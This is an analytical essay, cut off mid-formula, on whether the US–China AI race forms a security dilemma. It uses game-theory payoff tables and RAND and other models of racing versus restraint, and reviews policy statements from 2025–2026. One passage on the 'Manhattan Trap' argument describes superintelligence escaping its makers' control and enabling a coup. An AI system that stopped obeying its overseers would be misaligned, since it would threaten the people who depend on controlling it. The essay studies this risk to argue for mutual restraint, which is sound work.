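# The security dilemma in AI development and whether market forces can stabilise it

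## What a security dilemma is, and who is caught in it over AI

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to make itself safer make others less safe, so that they respond and all may end up worse off. Scholars of international relations use the idea to explain arms races and wars that neither side wanted. Since the late 2010s, some have applied it to artificial intelligence, mainly to the United States and China, the two leading producers of the technology. Both governments, and the companies that build the most capable AI systems, may prefer slower, safer development but fear that a rival will gain if they alone hold back. Whether that fear prevents unilateral restraint, meaning a slowdown or halt that rivals do not match, depends on specific facts about the technology and what the rivals want.

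The term goes back to the early Cold War. Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, described groups that live side by side with no higher authority over them. Such groups have to worry about attack, so they gather power. Even if no group is greedy, this makes their neighbours less secure, the neighbours prepare for the worst, and a "vicious circle" of security and power begins.

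*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) explains why peaceful states often can't recognise each other and stop arming. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid any coast and cut off any country's trade, whatever Britain intended. Even a rival that read British intentions correctly had to allow for the next government, since leaders cannot bind their successors. Governments are also bad at imagining how they look to others. Jervis quotes a 1949 Senate hearing in which the American Secretary of State, Dean Acheson, agreed that no country without aggressive plans had cause to fear the NATO treaty. An official who believes this will take any objection to the treaty as proof of hostility.

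### Attack, defence and four cases

Jervis argued that the strength of the dilemma depends on two things. The first is the balance between attack and defence. Attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to protect one's own. The balance depends partly on how much it costs to offset a dollar spent on attack. If it costs 50 cents, a $100 build-up draws a reply of $50, which draws one of $25, and the competition fades out. If it costs $1.20, the replies grow to $120, then $144, and so on. The balance also depends on whether a side does better by striking first with the forces it already has than by waiting. If it does, any crisis pushes both sides towards striking.

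The other variable is whether an observer can tell a defensive posture from an offensive one. Forts are recognisably defensive because they cannot occupy a neighbour's land, but tanks can be used to invade or to stop an invasion. Combining the two variables gives four cases.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states must arm like aggressors, and crises reward the first strike | A dilemma exists, but states can find policies that leave both fairly secure |
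| **Postures look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible; an aggressor's purchases give warning | Doubly stable |

Jervis thought most of history belongs in the top right. Europe before 1914 came close to the top left because its generals acted on a mistaken belief that attack had the advantage. They expected quick victories for whoever moved first, but trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage.

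AI fits the top row quite clearly. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place it in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are nearly indistinguishable and both sectors depend on it deeply. They make this argument in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues that the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned. To check military use, an inspector would have to look at the algorithms and training data that companies and armies most want to hide. Sarah Kreps adds that AI has no equivalent of a missile count, because progress is in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters.

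Jervis observed that states could learn something from a neighbour's railway or port when it had no commercial value, because only the army could want it. A data centre full of AI chips always has commercial value, so building one reveals very little. Inspecting the software doesn't settle the matter either, since a model that can find security holes in computer systems is useful to both attackers and defenders. Vaynman and Volpe do think that governments could deliberately separate military from civilian AI, for instance by requiring military AI to run on distinct hardware or to carry markers that outsiders can verify. That would move AI down a row, but no government has done it yet.

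The column is much harder to settle. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma*, an early application of the theory to AI, Meserole (2018) pointed out that we know neither how armies will use AI nor how powerful it will become. In the 1930s every major power knew roughly what radar, aircraft and mechanised artillery could do, but none knew how they would work together in battle until Germany overran Poland and France. With AI, we can only guess at even the rough capabilities several years from now.

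James Fearon still makes a serious argument for the right-hand column. Writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he doubts that even artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of task) would let a state disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival in a single strike. The attacker could never rehearse the strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, randomise its movements or disconnect its systems from networks. Jervis had treated secure nuclear retaliation as equivalent to an advantage for defence, so if Fearon is right, the great powers' survival is safer than talk of superweapons suggests. The difficulty, which Karl Mueller raises in his chapter, is that leaders act on what they expect AI to do. The generals of 1914 misjudged the balance between attack and defence, and defence's actual advantage did not prevent war.

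Classing AI as favouring either attack or defence may also be too crude. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, examines AI's effects on military force and deterrence, on the resources behind national power, and on how well states understand their surroundings. AI could favour the attacker in one of these areas and the defender in another.

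### Two payoff tables

Jervis also described the dilemma with game theory, which bears most directly on whether anyone should hold back alone. In a game between two states, A and B, each can restrain itself or race, meaning it develops AI as fast as it can. The numbers below rank the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with A's number first. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party would gain by changing only its own choice.

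| Prisoner's dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so the only equilibrium is for both to race. Each then gets 2, though both would prefer the 3 they would get if they both held back.

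The trust dilemma, which game theorists usually call the stag hunt, comes from a story of Rousseau's. A group of hunters will catch a stag and eat well if they all stay at their posts. If one of them runs off after a rabbit, he gets a smaller meal and the rest get nothing.

| Trust dilemma | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

The only change is that the 3s and 4s have swapped places, but there are now two equilibria. If B restrains, A does best to restrain as well (4 against 3), and if B races, A does best to race (2 against 1). Both mutual restraint and a mutual race can therefore hold by themselves, although both sides would regret the race.

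Whether a state is in a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma depends on whether it would be better off racing alone than sharing in restraint. A government is in a prisoner's dilemma if it expects the winner to gain lasting dominance, and in a trust dilemma if it thinks a lone racer would probably lose control of its own system or provoke a war.

If p is A's estimate of the chance that B will restrain, and the payoffs are amounts of value and not only ranks, then restraint in the trust dilemma is worth 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p, on average. Racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is the better choice when p is above one half, so it is enough to raise A's confidence past that point. To build that confidence, Jervis suggested inspection and splitting a large bargain into small steps, so that each side can check the last step before taking the next.

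In the prisoner's dilemma, the same calculation gives 1 + 2p for restraint and 2 + 2p for racing, so racing is one point better at every value of p. Even a state certain of its rival's restraint does better by exploiting it. Mutual restraint therefore requires a change in the payoffs. For example, a penalty that cuts the lone racer's payoff from 4 to 2 makes mutual restraint an equilibrium. Repetition can partly have the same effect, since a state that defects today loses its rival's cooperation tomorrow. Jervis noted that a prisoner's dilemma that repeats indefinitely can be analysed much like a stag hunt.

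Two further changes to the payoffs matter for AI. The first is to the 1 in the trust dilemma, which is the payoff to a state that restrains while its rival races. Jervis thought fear of this outcome drives the security dilemma more than anything else. If the payoff falls from 1 to −3, A does better by restraining only if the chance that B will restrain is more than five in six. If it rises to 1.75, the chance need only be more than one in five. A state that can survive being cheated can therefore restrain while it is still unsure what its rival will do.

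The other change applies if both sides come to rank a mutual race last because they expect it to end in disaster for everyone. This swaps the 1s and the 2s in the prisoner's dilemma table and turns the game into Chicken. Restraint is now the best reply to a rival who races. In each of the two equilibria, one side races and the other gives way, so both have a reason to look as if they will never give way. Believing that an AI race would be catastrophic therefore does not lead directly to mutual restraint.

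Officials have drawn up tables like these and got them wrong. In 1903 the British officer W. G. Nicholson compared the outcomes if only Britain built railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, if only Russia did, and if both did. He concluded that Britain should build, but he left out the case in which neither country did.

### Two meanings of "stable"

People who write about AI competition use "stable" in two senses, which causes much confusion. Game theorists call restraint stable when no one wants to abandon it. Security scholars more often mean that the risk of war is low, and Kreps and colleagues note that the papers in their collection generally use the word when discussing conflict between states.

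Either of these can exist without the other. The mutual race is an equilibrium in both tables above, and two states racing at full speed may still be very unlikely to fight if each could retaliate after any attack. A halt, by contrast, might last for years while each side watches for a secret project that would justify an attack. Kreps's own chapter argues that fast, visible progress towards AGI would be more stabilising than a long, unclear approach, because uncertainty about rivals leads to miscalculation. This claim is about the risk of war, and it could be true even if nobody ever slowed down.

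### Firms against firms, states against states

In The Indian Express' *US and China are unlikely to limit the development of increasingly capable AI systems* (2026), the policy analyst Bharath Reddy describes competition between companies and between countries as one collective action problem at two levels. A company that delays a product, spends heavily on safety or withholds a powerful capability may lose customers and investors to its competitors, and a country that limits its companies may give its rival an advantage. Strictly, only the states face a security dilemma, because the companies fear losing business rather than being conquered, but the payoffs can have the same structure. Miles Brundage, in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each written into their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if others do.

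Competition between states and competition between firms each give people a reason not to slow the other. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects American examples. Vice President Vance warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", and the head of an industry group called a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws "important in the race against China". Rivalry between states thus helps protect firms from regulation. Competition between firms, in turn, makes it harder for states to slow down. A government that wanted to promise restraint abroad would have to impose it on companies at home, which have commercial reasons to resist, and a rival government may see every product launch as a national advance. Kreps worries that escalation could start from a corporate misstep that no government chose.

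This was roughly the position after President Trump and President Xi met in Washington in September 2026. According to Reddy, Trump wanted to leave AI development largely as it was, even though the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had just called for international cooperation, while Xi stressed both countries' responsibility to keep AI under human control. The official accounts referred to dialogue.

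Unlike states, firms have a government above them. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, illustrates the difference with stock markets. Trading firms automated to beat each other by milliseconds, which caused "flash crashes" in which prices swung sharply within moments. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading for everyone at once, so no firm loses by stopping. Nobody can impose a circuit breaker on states, so they would have to agree on one.

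### What leaving AI to markets and exchange would involve

The proposal to leave AI to market forces and the exchange of knowledge combines two policies that a government could adopt separately. At home, the government would set no limit on how capable AI systems become or how fast. Pressure from customers, investors, insurers and competitors, along with the threat of lawsuits, would determine how careful developers are, and the authorities would step in after something had gone wrong. Abroad, researchers would publish, engineers would change employers, companies would sell chips and access to their models across borders, and some would release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. American policy in 2026 is closer to the first policy than the second, since it leaves companies largely free but restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China to protect a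 lead.

Meserole gave an early reason why trade might calm the rivalry. Markets provide information about what a rival's AI can do, and a lack of that information feeds the security dilemma. He compared three courses for Washington and Beijing. He dismissed fully open trade in commercial AI, with joint bodies to monitor military uses, because neither side would accept that much dependence on the other. Complete separation of the two industries would cost too much and destroy the market as a source of information. He settled for a mixture he called the "least worst option", with fairly free trade in AI applications, strict controls on the hardware behind them, and official channels for sharing information about whatever the controls covered.

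The argument that markets can stabilise AI competition by giving rivals information about each other depends on the strongest systems being sold. Rivals can judge roughly what a developer can do from the products it sells, but they learn nothing from models that a company or an army keeps for its own use, which are the ones a nervous government would most want to know about.

### Whether this is an arms race at all

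Scharre objects to the phrase "AI arms race" on two grounds. The first is that AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon, more like electricity or the internal combustion engine than a missile. The second is that spending doesn't fit the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, in which rivalry makes both sides' military budgets grow abnormally fast. That means growth above 10% a year, and sometimes 20 to 25%, against a historical norm of 4 to 5%. An outside estimate put American defence spending on AI at $5 billion in fiscal 2020, about 0.7% of a budget of more than $700 billion.

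That figure is a share and Wallace's test is about growth, but the objection still holds. If the Pentagon had doubled its AI spending in a single year, its total budget would have risen by about 0.7%. Private companies spend far more on AI than armies do, but mostly not on weapons.

The figure is also six years old, and official language has changed since. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy. According to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, the strategy held that speed wins and that moving too slowly is now a greater risk than moving imperfectly. This is evidence of haste, but it does not show that budgets have passed Wallace's threshold.

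If Scharre is right, the security dilemma still exists, even without a large arms budget. It requires only that one side's gain in capability makes the other less secure and that the other responds. Scharre expects harm in two forms. Armies may automate more and more decisions to keep up with each other's speed, until wars move faster than commanders can control or stop them. They may also field systems before testing them properly. Scharre's example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft whose developers, under schedule pressure, ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The case shows how haste can cut testing short, though the pressure came from a funding deadline and not from a foreign rival.

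Scharre also advised governments to stop declaring an AI arms race, because this encourages others to take shortcuts. Arbel and Tokson think such talk can create a security dilemma where none existed, because each government sees the other's acceleration as a sign of aggressive intent. How much this matters depends on the payoffs. In a trust dilemma, a speech about winning lowers the rival's estimate of p, and if that estimate falls below the threshold, both sides race even though neither wanted to. The speech makes no difference in a prisoner's dilemma, because both sides would race anyway.

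## The case that nobody can afford to slow down alone

The usual argument against slowing down alone is that it only changes who builds a powerful system first. If one developer pauses and its rival carries on, the rival still builds the system, and the more careful developer has less say over it. The pause has then set the careful developer back a good deal and made nobody much safer. This argument is made both by people who are happy with the speed of AI development and by people who find it alarming.

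Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wants common safety standards and outside scrutiny for the whole industry. When an interviewer asked him in September 2026 why companies like his didn't simply slow down, he said Anthropic had done so several times, but didn't say what it had slowed or for how long. He added that one company's restraint does nothing to reduce the pressure on an industry full of competitors, according to WBOI's *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (2026). Jay Clayton, the American Director of National Intelligence, applies the same reasoning to countries. He opposes a pause because he thinks it would be poor strategy for America to back away while others develop the technology, Asianet Newsable reports in *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

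### The RAND model

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND paper, turns this argument into a small mathematical model of why countries would race at all. An older model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman looked at how much competing teams skimp on safety.

Two countries choose at the same moment, each without knowing the other's choice. The baseline strategy develops AGI at an ordinary pace. The accelerated strategy is faster because it moves resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one country will get AGI, and four quantities decide what each choice is worth:

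- A is the payoff to the country that gets AGI first. (A and B stand for payoffs here, no longer for the two states.)
- B is the payoff to the other country. It is above zero, because the loser can still adopt the technology later.
- x is the chance that a country on the baseline strategy comes first when its rival accelerates. It is below one half. If both choose the same strategy, each has an even chance.
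- c is a cost that both countries bear when AGI arrives, if either of them accelerated. It covers misuse, loss of control and war between great powers.

Abraham and colleagues do not assign values to these quantities. As an illustration, suppose A is 100, B is 20, x is 0.2 and c is 15. One country's expected payoffs are then as follows, and the other's are symmetric.

| | Rival on baseline | Rival accelerates |
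|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | ½A + ½B = 60 | xA + (1 − x)B − c = 21 |
| **Accelerate** | (1 − x)A + xB − c = 69 | ½A + ½B − c = 45 |

Accelerating is better in both columns, so both countries accelerate and get 45 each, which is 15 less than if neither had accelerated. Each still has an even chance of coming first, so neither gains an edge.

The general condition comes from the left-hand column. Against a rival on the baseline, accelerating raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, and coming first is worth A − B more than coming second. The price is c. So both countries accelerate, whatever they expect of each other, if

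(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

Here the left side is 0.3 × 80 = 24, well above 15. In the right-hand column, the rival has already imposed c on everyone, so accelerating is still worth 24 and adds no further harm. This is how the model represents the claim that restraint by one side does not make anyone safer.

If c rises above 24, the better choice in the left-hand column changes from racing to holding back. With c at 30, a country whose rival holds back gets 60 by also holding back and 54 by racing. If the rival races, the country gets 30 by racing and 6 by holding back. This is the trust dilemma, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

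Even then, a country needs to be very confident that its rival will hold back before it does so itself. Let p again be its estimate of the chance that the rival will hold back. Accelerating always gains 24, and it adds the harm c only when the rival would have held back, so the expected harm is pc. Restraint is the better choice only if pc is more than 24. If c is 30, p has to be above 0.8. On these numbers, a government that saw a three in four chance of its rival holding back would still be right to race, even if it believed that a race would be very harmful.

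### What changes if the game repeats

Governments revise their AI programmes over time, so Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in every round. AGI may arrive in any round, which ends the game. If it doesn't, both countries collect a smaller return from the AI they have built so far.

Suppose first that each country picks one strategy and sticks to it. Restraint can now be the better choice if holding back earns more in the meantime than being the only one to race. The sooner AGI is likely to arrive, the bigger that difference has to be. With the numbers above, it has to be at least 1 point a round if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and at least 9 points if the chance is 50%. Holding back may not earn more at all, since a developer that releases better models sooner will usually sell more of them.

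Countries can also react to each other. Under a grim trigger strategy, both hold back until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. The country that accelerates first improves its chance of winning only if AGI arrives in that same round, before its rival can respond. If AGI arrives later, the race is even and that country also incurs c. When the returns before AGI arrives are the same whatever the countries do, Abraham and colleagues' formula shows that restraint holds if c is greater than 24 times the chance that AGI arrives within a round. With c at 15, restraint holds even if that chance is as high as 62%.

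So the same numbers that rule out mutual restraint in a single decision can support it when the decision repeats. For this to work, each round has to be long enough for one country to notice that the other has sped up, and then to speed up itself. If a secret project could run for years, the whole race might fit inside one round, and the countries would be back in the original prisoner's dilemma. A known end date would also remove the incentive for restraint. In the last round there is no future cooperation to protect, so both countries race. Knowing this, they race in the round before, and so on back to the first.

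None of this helps a country that holds back no matter what its rival does. In the repeated game, the threat of a race restrains the rival, and a country that always holds back gives up that threat.

### When only the gap matters

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) gives a bleaker version. The paper is mainly about what it costs people to check what AI systems have done, but it briefly sketches the arms race as an extension. In the sketch, each country's security equals its own AI capability minus ψ times its rival's, where ψ measures rivalry. If ψ is 1, a country's security depends only on the gap between the two countries' capabilities.

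If both countries start with a capability of 100 and ψ is 1, each has a security score of zero. If one then pauses while the other grows to 120, the first country's score falls to −20, even though its technology is as good as before. If both grow to 120, both scores are zero. Catalini and colleagues add that alignment work, which keeps AI systems doing what people intend, slows the growth of capability, so each country does as little of it as it can. They conclude that "slowing down unilaterally is not an option", and they expect competing AI companies to behave the same way.

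The formula doesn't penalise countries for worse alignment. A country that cares only about capability will cut anything that slows capability down, even with ψ at zero and no rival. Alignment falls to its minimum because the countries' goals leave out safety, not because of their rivalry. Rivalry does make the race pointless, because the two countries' gains cancel out.

Catalini and colleagues justify this by arguing that governments in a contest give more weight to domination by a rival, which is an immediate danger, than to misaligned AI, which is a later one. That may well describe how governments behave, but as an account of what they ought to do, it assumes its conclusion. Once the formula includes some harm from unsafe AI, the outcome depends on how large that harm is relative to the harm of falling behind, which is the comparison in the RAND model.

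Their own remedy is also more restrained than an all-out race. They want a coalition of democracies that would admit AI services to its markets only if they met safety standards that others could verify. A developer that cut alignment work would then lose customers.

### Staying ahead

For the country that leads in AI, the natural conclusion is that it must stay ahead. President Trump reached that conclusion in September 2026, after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and several of his rivals agreed. AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* reports that Trump responded the next day that America was leading China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins". He also thought winning would help to deal with the risks. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, was more willing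 to discuss guardrails but called losing the edge to China a national security threat.

The administration has hardly changed its position since. In June, the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* had already credited America's lead to its refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". In October Trump put Clayton in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force", which has until about the start of February 2027 to review the risks and existing laws. Bloomberg's *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton* reports that Trump instead supports a voluntary scheme of outside safety audits and stronger internal controls. In Shenzhen on 19 November, he told Asian and Pacific leaders that America opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Hurriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026). The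 next day he said that he and Xi had agreed on "some joint guardrails", but he gave no specifics, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026).

Trump and Clark both reject stopping alone, but for different reasons. Trump doesn't think a race would do much harm, and he calls the warnings "a hoax" in The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. In the RAND model, his view means a small c, so America would gain very little from mutual restraint and has no reason to negotiate for it. Clark and Amodei think c is large. They would gain a great deal from mutual restraint, so they ask for common rules and, eventually, for talks with China.

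Trump's remark that winning would help with the risks is a separate claim, because in the RAND model a race does the same harm whoever wins it. If an American victory made AGI much safer than a Chinese one, racing would bring some safety as well as advantage, and the case for staying ahead would be stronger. Supporting that claim requires an argument about what the winner would do differently, particularly if it had cut its safety work to win.

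The administration also accepts this logic for countries but not for companies. David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology, told the AI companies that if their unreleased models were so frightening, they should slow down and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". His reason, The Straits Times reports, was that a company faces huge product-liability claims if its model enables a damaging cyberattack. A company that raced would therefore bear part of the cost itself, and could avoid that part by stopping. No court can impose comparable liability on a state. But this distinction holds only for harms that a company could be made to pay for, and the worst outcomes that Clark and Amodei describe are too large for that.

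Amodei starts from the same premise as Trump but reaches a more limited conclusion. As *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) describes his proposal, American companies can use their lead over China to slow down and work on safety. If they slow down by more than that lead, Chinese projects will overtake them. He therefore wants tighter chip controls and better security at AI companies, to widen the lead over the next three to five years.

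### Speeding up to reduce the risk of war

Sarah Kreps goes further and argues that acceleration could make relations between states safer. In her chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, she bases this on the idea of a "pre-AGI zone", a period when everyone expects transformative AI but nobody can tell how close a rival is. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union understood each other poorly and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Passing through the zone faster would leave less time for such mistakes.

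She also expects AGI to be useful to diplomats. Governments could use it to forecast how a rival would interpret a blockade, or what sanctions would do to their own economies. She imagines states and companies building separate systems that follow common rules for testing and presenting results. If two hostile governments got roughly similar forecasts of where a confrontation would lead, they would be less likely to start one by mistake.

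The nuclear comparison doesn't fit her argument very well. The period she describes began when the atomic bomb arrived, and the worst crisis came 17 years later. If AGI followed that pattern, reaching it sooner would make the dangerous years start earlier without shortening them.

Her argument also depends on rivals being able to see each other's progress. She assumes governments can follow published test results, the size of training runs and similar signs, even if companies keep their designs secret. But she concedes that openness is itself a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that reveals what it can do may lose out to one that doesn't. She suggests China might see an advantage in secrecy. A race makes secrecy more tempting, and a fast race in secret would leave states as uncertain as before, with less time to find out what their rivals can do.

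Acceleration saves less time the closer AGI already is. Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, and cutting ten years from that wait would remove many opportunities for a fatal misunderstanding. Miles Brundage, in the next chapter of the same collection, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. Progress since then has been much closer to his timetable than to hers, which leaves few years of ambiguity to cut.

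Brundage thinks speed is the danger. He writes that companies used to hold finished models back for many months, but outside testers now often get only a few days to a few weeks. He attributes the change partly to better safety procedures and partly to competition. Kreps could accept all of this, because she is mainly worried about war between states, while he is also worried about accidents and misuse. A faster race might reduce the risk of war but increase the risks of accidents and misuse, and her chapter doesn't weigh these against each other.

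### The prize, and how long it lasts

The argument against slowing down alone needs a large prize for coming first, but the value of racing also depends on how much it improves a country's odds. In the example above, coming first is worth 80 more to a country than coming second. Racing raises its chance of coming first by 30 percentage points, so racing is worth only 24. The claim that "whoever wins AI wins" is about the 80, but a government deciding whether to race needs the 24, and to work that out it needs some idea of how much its own pace affects the result.

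Neither model shows that the prize is large. Abraham and colleagues define AGI as a sharp break from existing AI with materially different payoffs, so they assume a large difference from the start. James Fearon argues that nuclear deterrence would survive AGI. If he is right, coming second would be bad for a great power but wouldn't mean conquest. In the example, raising B from 20 to 60 lowers the value of racing from 24 to 12, which is below the cost of 15, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust dilemma.

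The case also depends on the winner's advantage lasting. The RAND model ends when AGI arrives, and the payoffs A and B cover everything afterwards, so it doesn't model the loser catching up. If the loser caught up quickly, A and B would be close together. Abraham and colleagues mention that a follower might even do better by learning from the leader's efforts.

Some current evidence suggests that leads in AI are short. According to figures Kumari cites from Fortune, the United States has 74% of the world's computing power, but its companies are only months ahead in performance. One measurement firm found that Chinese models could handle about 75% of the engineering tasks it tracked, at around a fifth of the cost of American ones. Catalini and colleagues weaken their own case by saying they expect export controls to work only for a while, because better algorithms reduce the hardware that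 a dangerous system needs and open-weight models have already spread widely. A country gains less from having a capability first when that capability spreads quickly.

A lead of a few months could still be decisive if the leader used it to automate its own research and pull further ahead. The catch-up times measured so far come from ordinary competition between models, and may not hold for a system that can automate research.

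### The harm from racing

The models are least clear about how much harm a race does and whose choices cause it. In the RAND model, both countries suffer the full harm, c, if either accelerates. This is a strange assumption, because in the model only one country develops AGI, and the baseline strategy produces a safer kind. If one country accelerates but the careful one wins, both still suffer as if the more dangerous AGI had been built. The assumption is defensible for some harms, such as war, which a race might cause whoever won it. It makes much less sense for the danger that people lose control of the AGI.

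Changing that assumption matters most for a country with a clear lead. Suppose the leader has a 90% chance of coming first if it races, and 80% if it holds back while its rival races. Under the RAND rule, it does better by racing, which gives it 77, than by holding back, which gives it 69. If the penalty instead applies only when the winner raced, racing still gives 77 but holding back gives 81, so the leader does better by slowing down alone. For two evenly matched countries, racing is still better, because holding back against a racing rival would give 24 and racing 45. The case against slowing down alone is therefore weakest for the country whose president relies on it most, as long as that country's lead is secure.

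Two racing countries might also do more harm than one. If one country racing causes a harm of 15 and two cause a harm of 45, each country gets 15 when both race but 21 when it holds back and its rival races, so the game becomes Chicken. Abraham and colleagues consider Chicken unrealistic under their assumptions, but they list the fixed harm among the assumptions that might change the game. Models in which restraint serves a state's own interest usually start from a much higher estimate of the harm.

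Nobody knows the true value of c, and the two countries may disagree about it, though in the RAND model they agree. Suppose that one government puts the harm from a race at 5 and the other puts it at 40, with the prize and the odds as before. The first government races, because 24 is more than 5. The second would have kept to a bargain, but under the RAND rule its restraint prevents none of the harm once the first races, so it races too.

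## The case that holding back together serves each state's own interest

The argument for racing depends on the prize being very large. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that it is, but argue that this makes the race too dangerous to enter. They wrote soon after a commission that advises Congress on China recommended pursuing AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Their paper is about superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly every mental task, rather than AGI.

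Katzke and Futerman take two premises from advocates of racing to build superintelligence. The first is that superintelligence would give whoever built it first a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear-armed rival. The second is that governments know this and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who believes both premises should want to avoid the race, though they don't claim that either is true.

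### Three dangers

One danger is war. To be decisive, superintelligence would have to cancel out nuclear deterrence, and a rival who saw that coming would have a reason to attack first. It might use cyberattacks or conventional strikes on data centres and chip factories, hoping to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways in which an American project might avoid provoking China, and think that none of them works:

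- China might not realise what is at stake. But then it wouldn't be racing, and America would have no reason to race either.
- America might hide the project. But its data centres, power use and supply chains would be very hard to conceal.
- China might expect to win, and so see no need to attack. But then the race is close, and America has no time to spare for safety work.

People could also lose control of the system. An AI that could defeat the strongest armies would threaten its own makers if it stopped obeying them. Losing control is also more likely if AI can give one state a decisive advantage. Such a lead probably requires a sudden jump in capability, because rivals could keep up or intervene if AI improved gradually. A sudden jump would leave very little time to develop new methods of control.

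The last danger is to politics at home. The company, project leader or security officials who controlled the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country, which would make a coup much easier. A fast, secret project would also escape public oversight. Winning a race meant to defend democracy might therefore end democracy in America.

These dangers don't all carry the same weight with a government, and the case for mutual restraint depends heavily on loss of control. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also oppose racing, but they see reasons to doubt that a rival would start a preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over seemingly harmless computing. On the other hand, the United States did risk nuclear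 war over the missiles in Cuba. The danger to democracy may not deter decision-makers who expect to be in control themselves.

### Why survival makes it a trust dilemma

A state that only wants to survive gains nothing by building superintelligence when nobody else is building it. Mutual restraint leaves it about as safe as it is now, and racing alone exposes it to all three dangers. Restraint is therefore the best reply to restraint, which makes this a trust dilemma. (Katzke and Futerman's payoff table seems to have two numbers swapped, which would make restraint best even against a racer, but their text is clear.)

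The same state may still choose to build superintelligence if a rival might race. In one example, America is close to superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If America holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, and it counts a Chinese victory as no better than human extinction. America therefore builds, because building carries a 10% risk of the worst outcome and waiting carries a 20% risk.

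The example also shows that restraint takes more trust when building seems less dangerous. At a 10% risk of ruin, America would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China was not building. At a 40% risk, being 60% sure would be enough. Katzke and Futerman argue that an agreement could work even if inspections were far from perfect. That is right if leaders think building is very dangerous, but not if they think the risk is 10%.

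The premise about survival matters just as much, because a government that wants dominance for its own sake may again face a prisoner's dilemma. Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has said it wants "global AI dominance". Katzke and Futerman's argument works best against people who say they would race only out of fear.

### A model with a leader and a follower

Katzke and Futerman's game treats the two states as equals. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) allow one state to be ahead and calculate how bad a catastrophe must look before each state would rather pause. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which in October 2025 published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely.

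Each country chooses once, either to pause or to race. Four quantities decide what the choices are worth:

- Δ is the capability gap, meaning how far the leader is ahead. It is zero if the countries are level.
- W is the winner's advantage, between 0 and 1. A country that wins safely gets 1 and a country that loses safely gets 1 − W, so when W is 1 the loser gets nothing.
- C is the cost of uncontrolled AI. If the winner loses control of its system, both countries get −C. When W is 1, a C of 1 means that catastrophe is as much worse than defeat as defeat is worse than victory.
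- σ is technological uncertainty. The higher it is, the less the leader can count on winning.

Roussel and colleagues assume a 15% chance of catastrophe if a country that raced wins, and none if a country that paused wins. They base the 15% loosely on surveys in which between 38% and 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of disasters on this scale. The surveys covered advanced AI in general, not the difference between racing and pausing, so the figure is a judgement.

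In this model, a country that "pauses" moves more slowly but can still win, and it always ends up with a safe system. The model therefore compares a careful race with a careless one, whereas in Katzke and Futerman's version of restraint, nobody builds superintelligence at all.

When both countries make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

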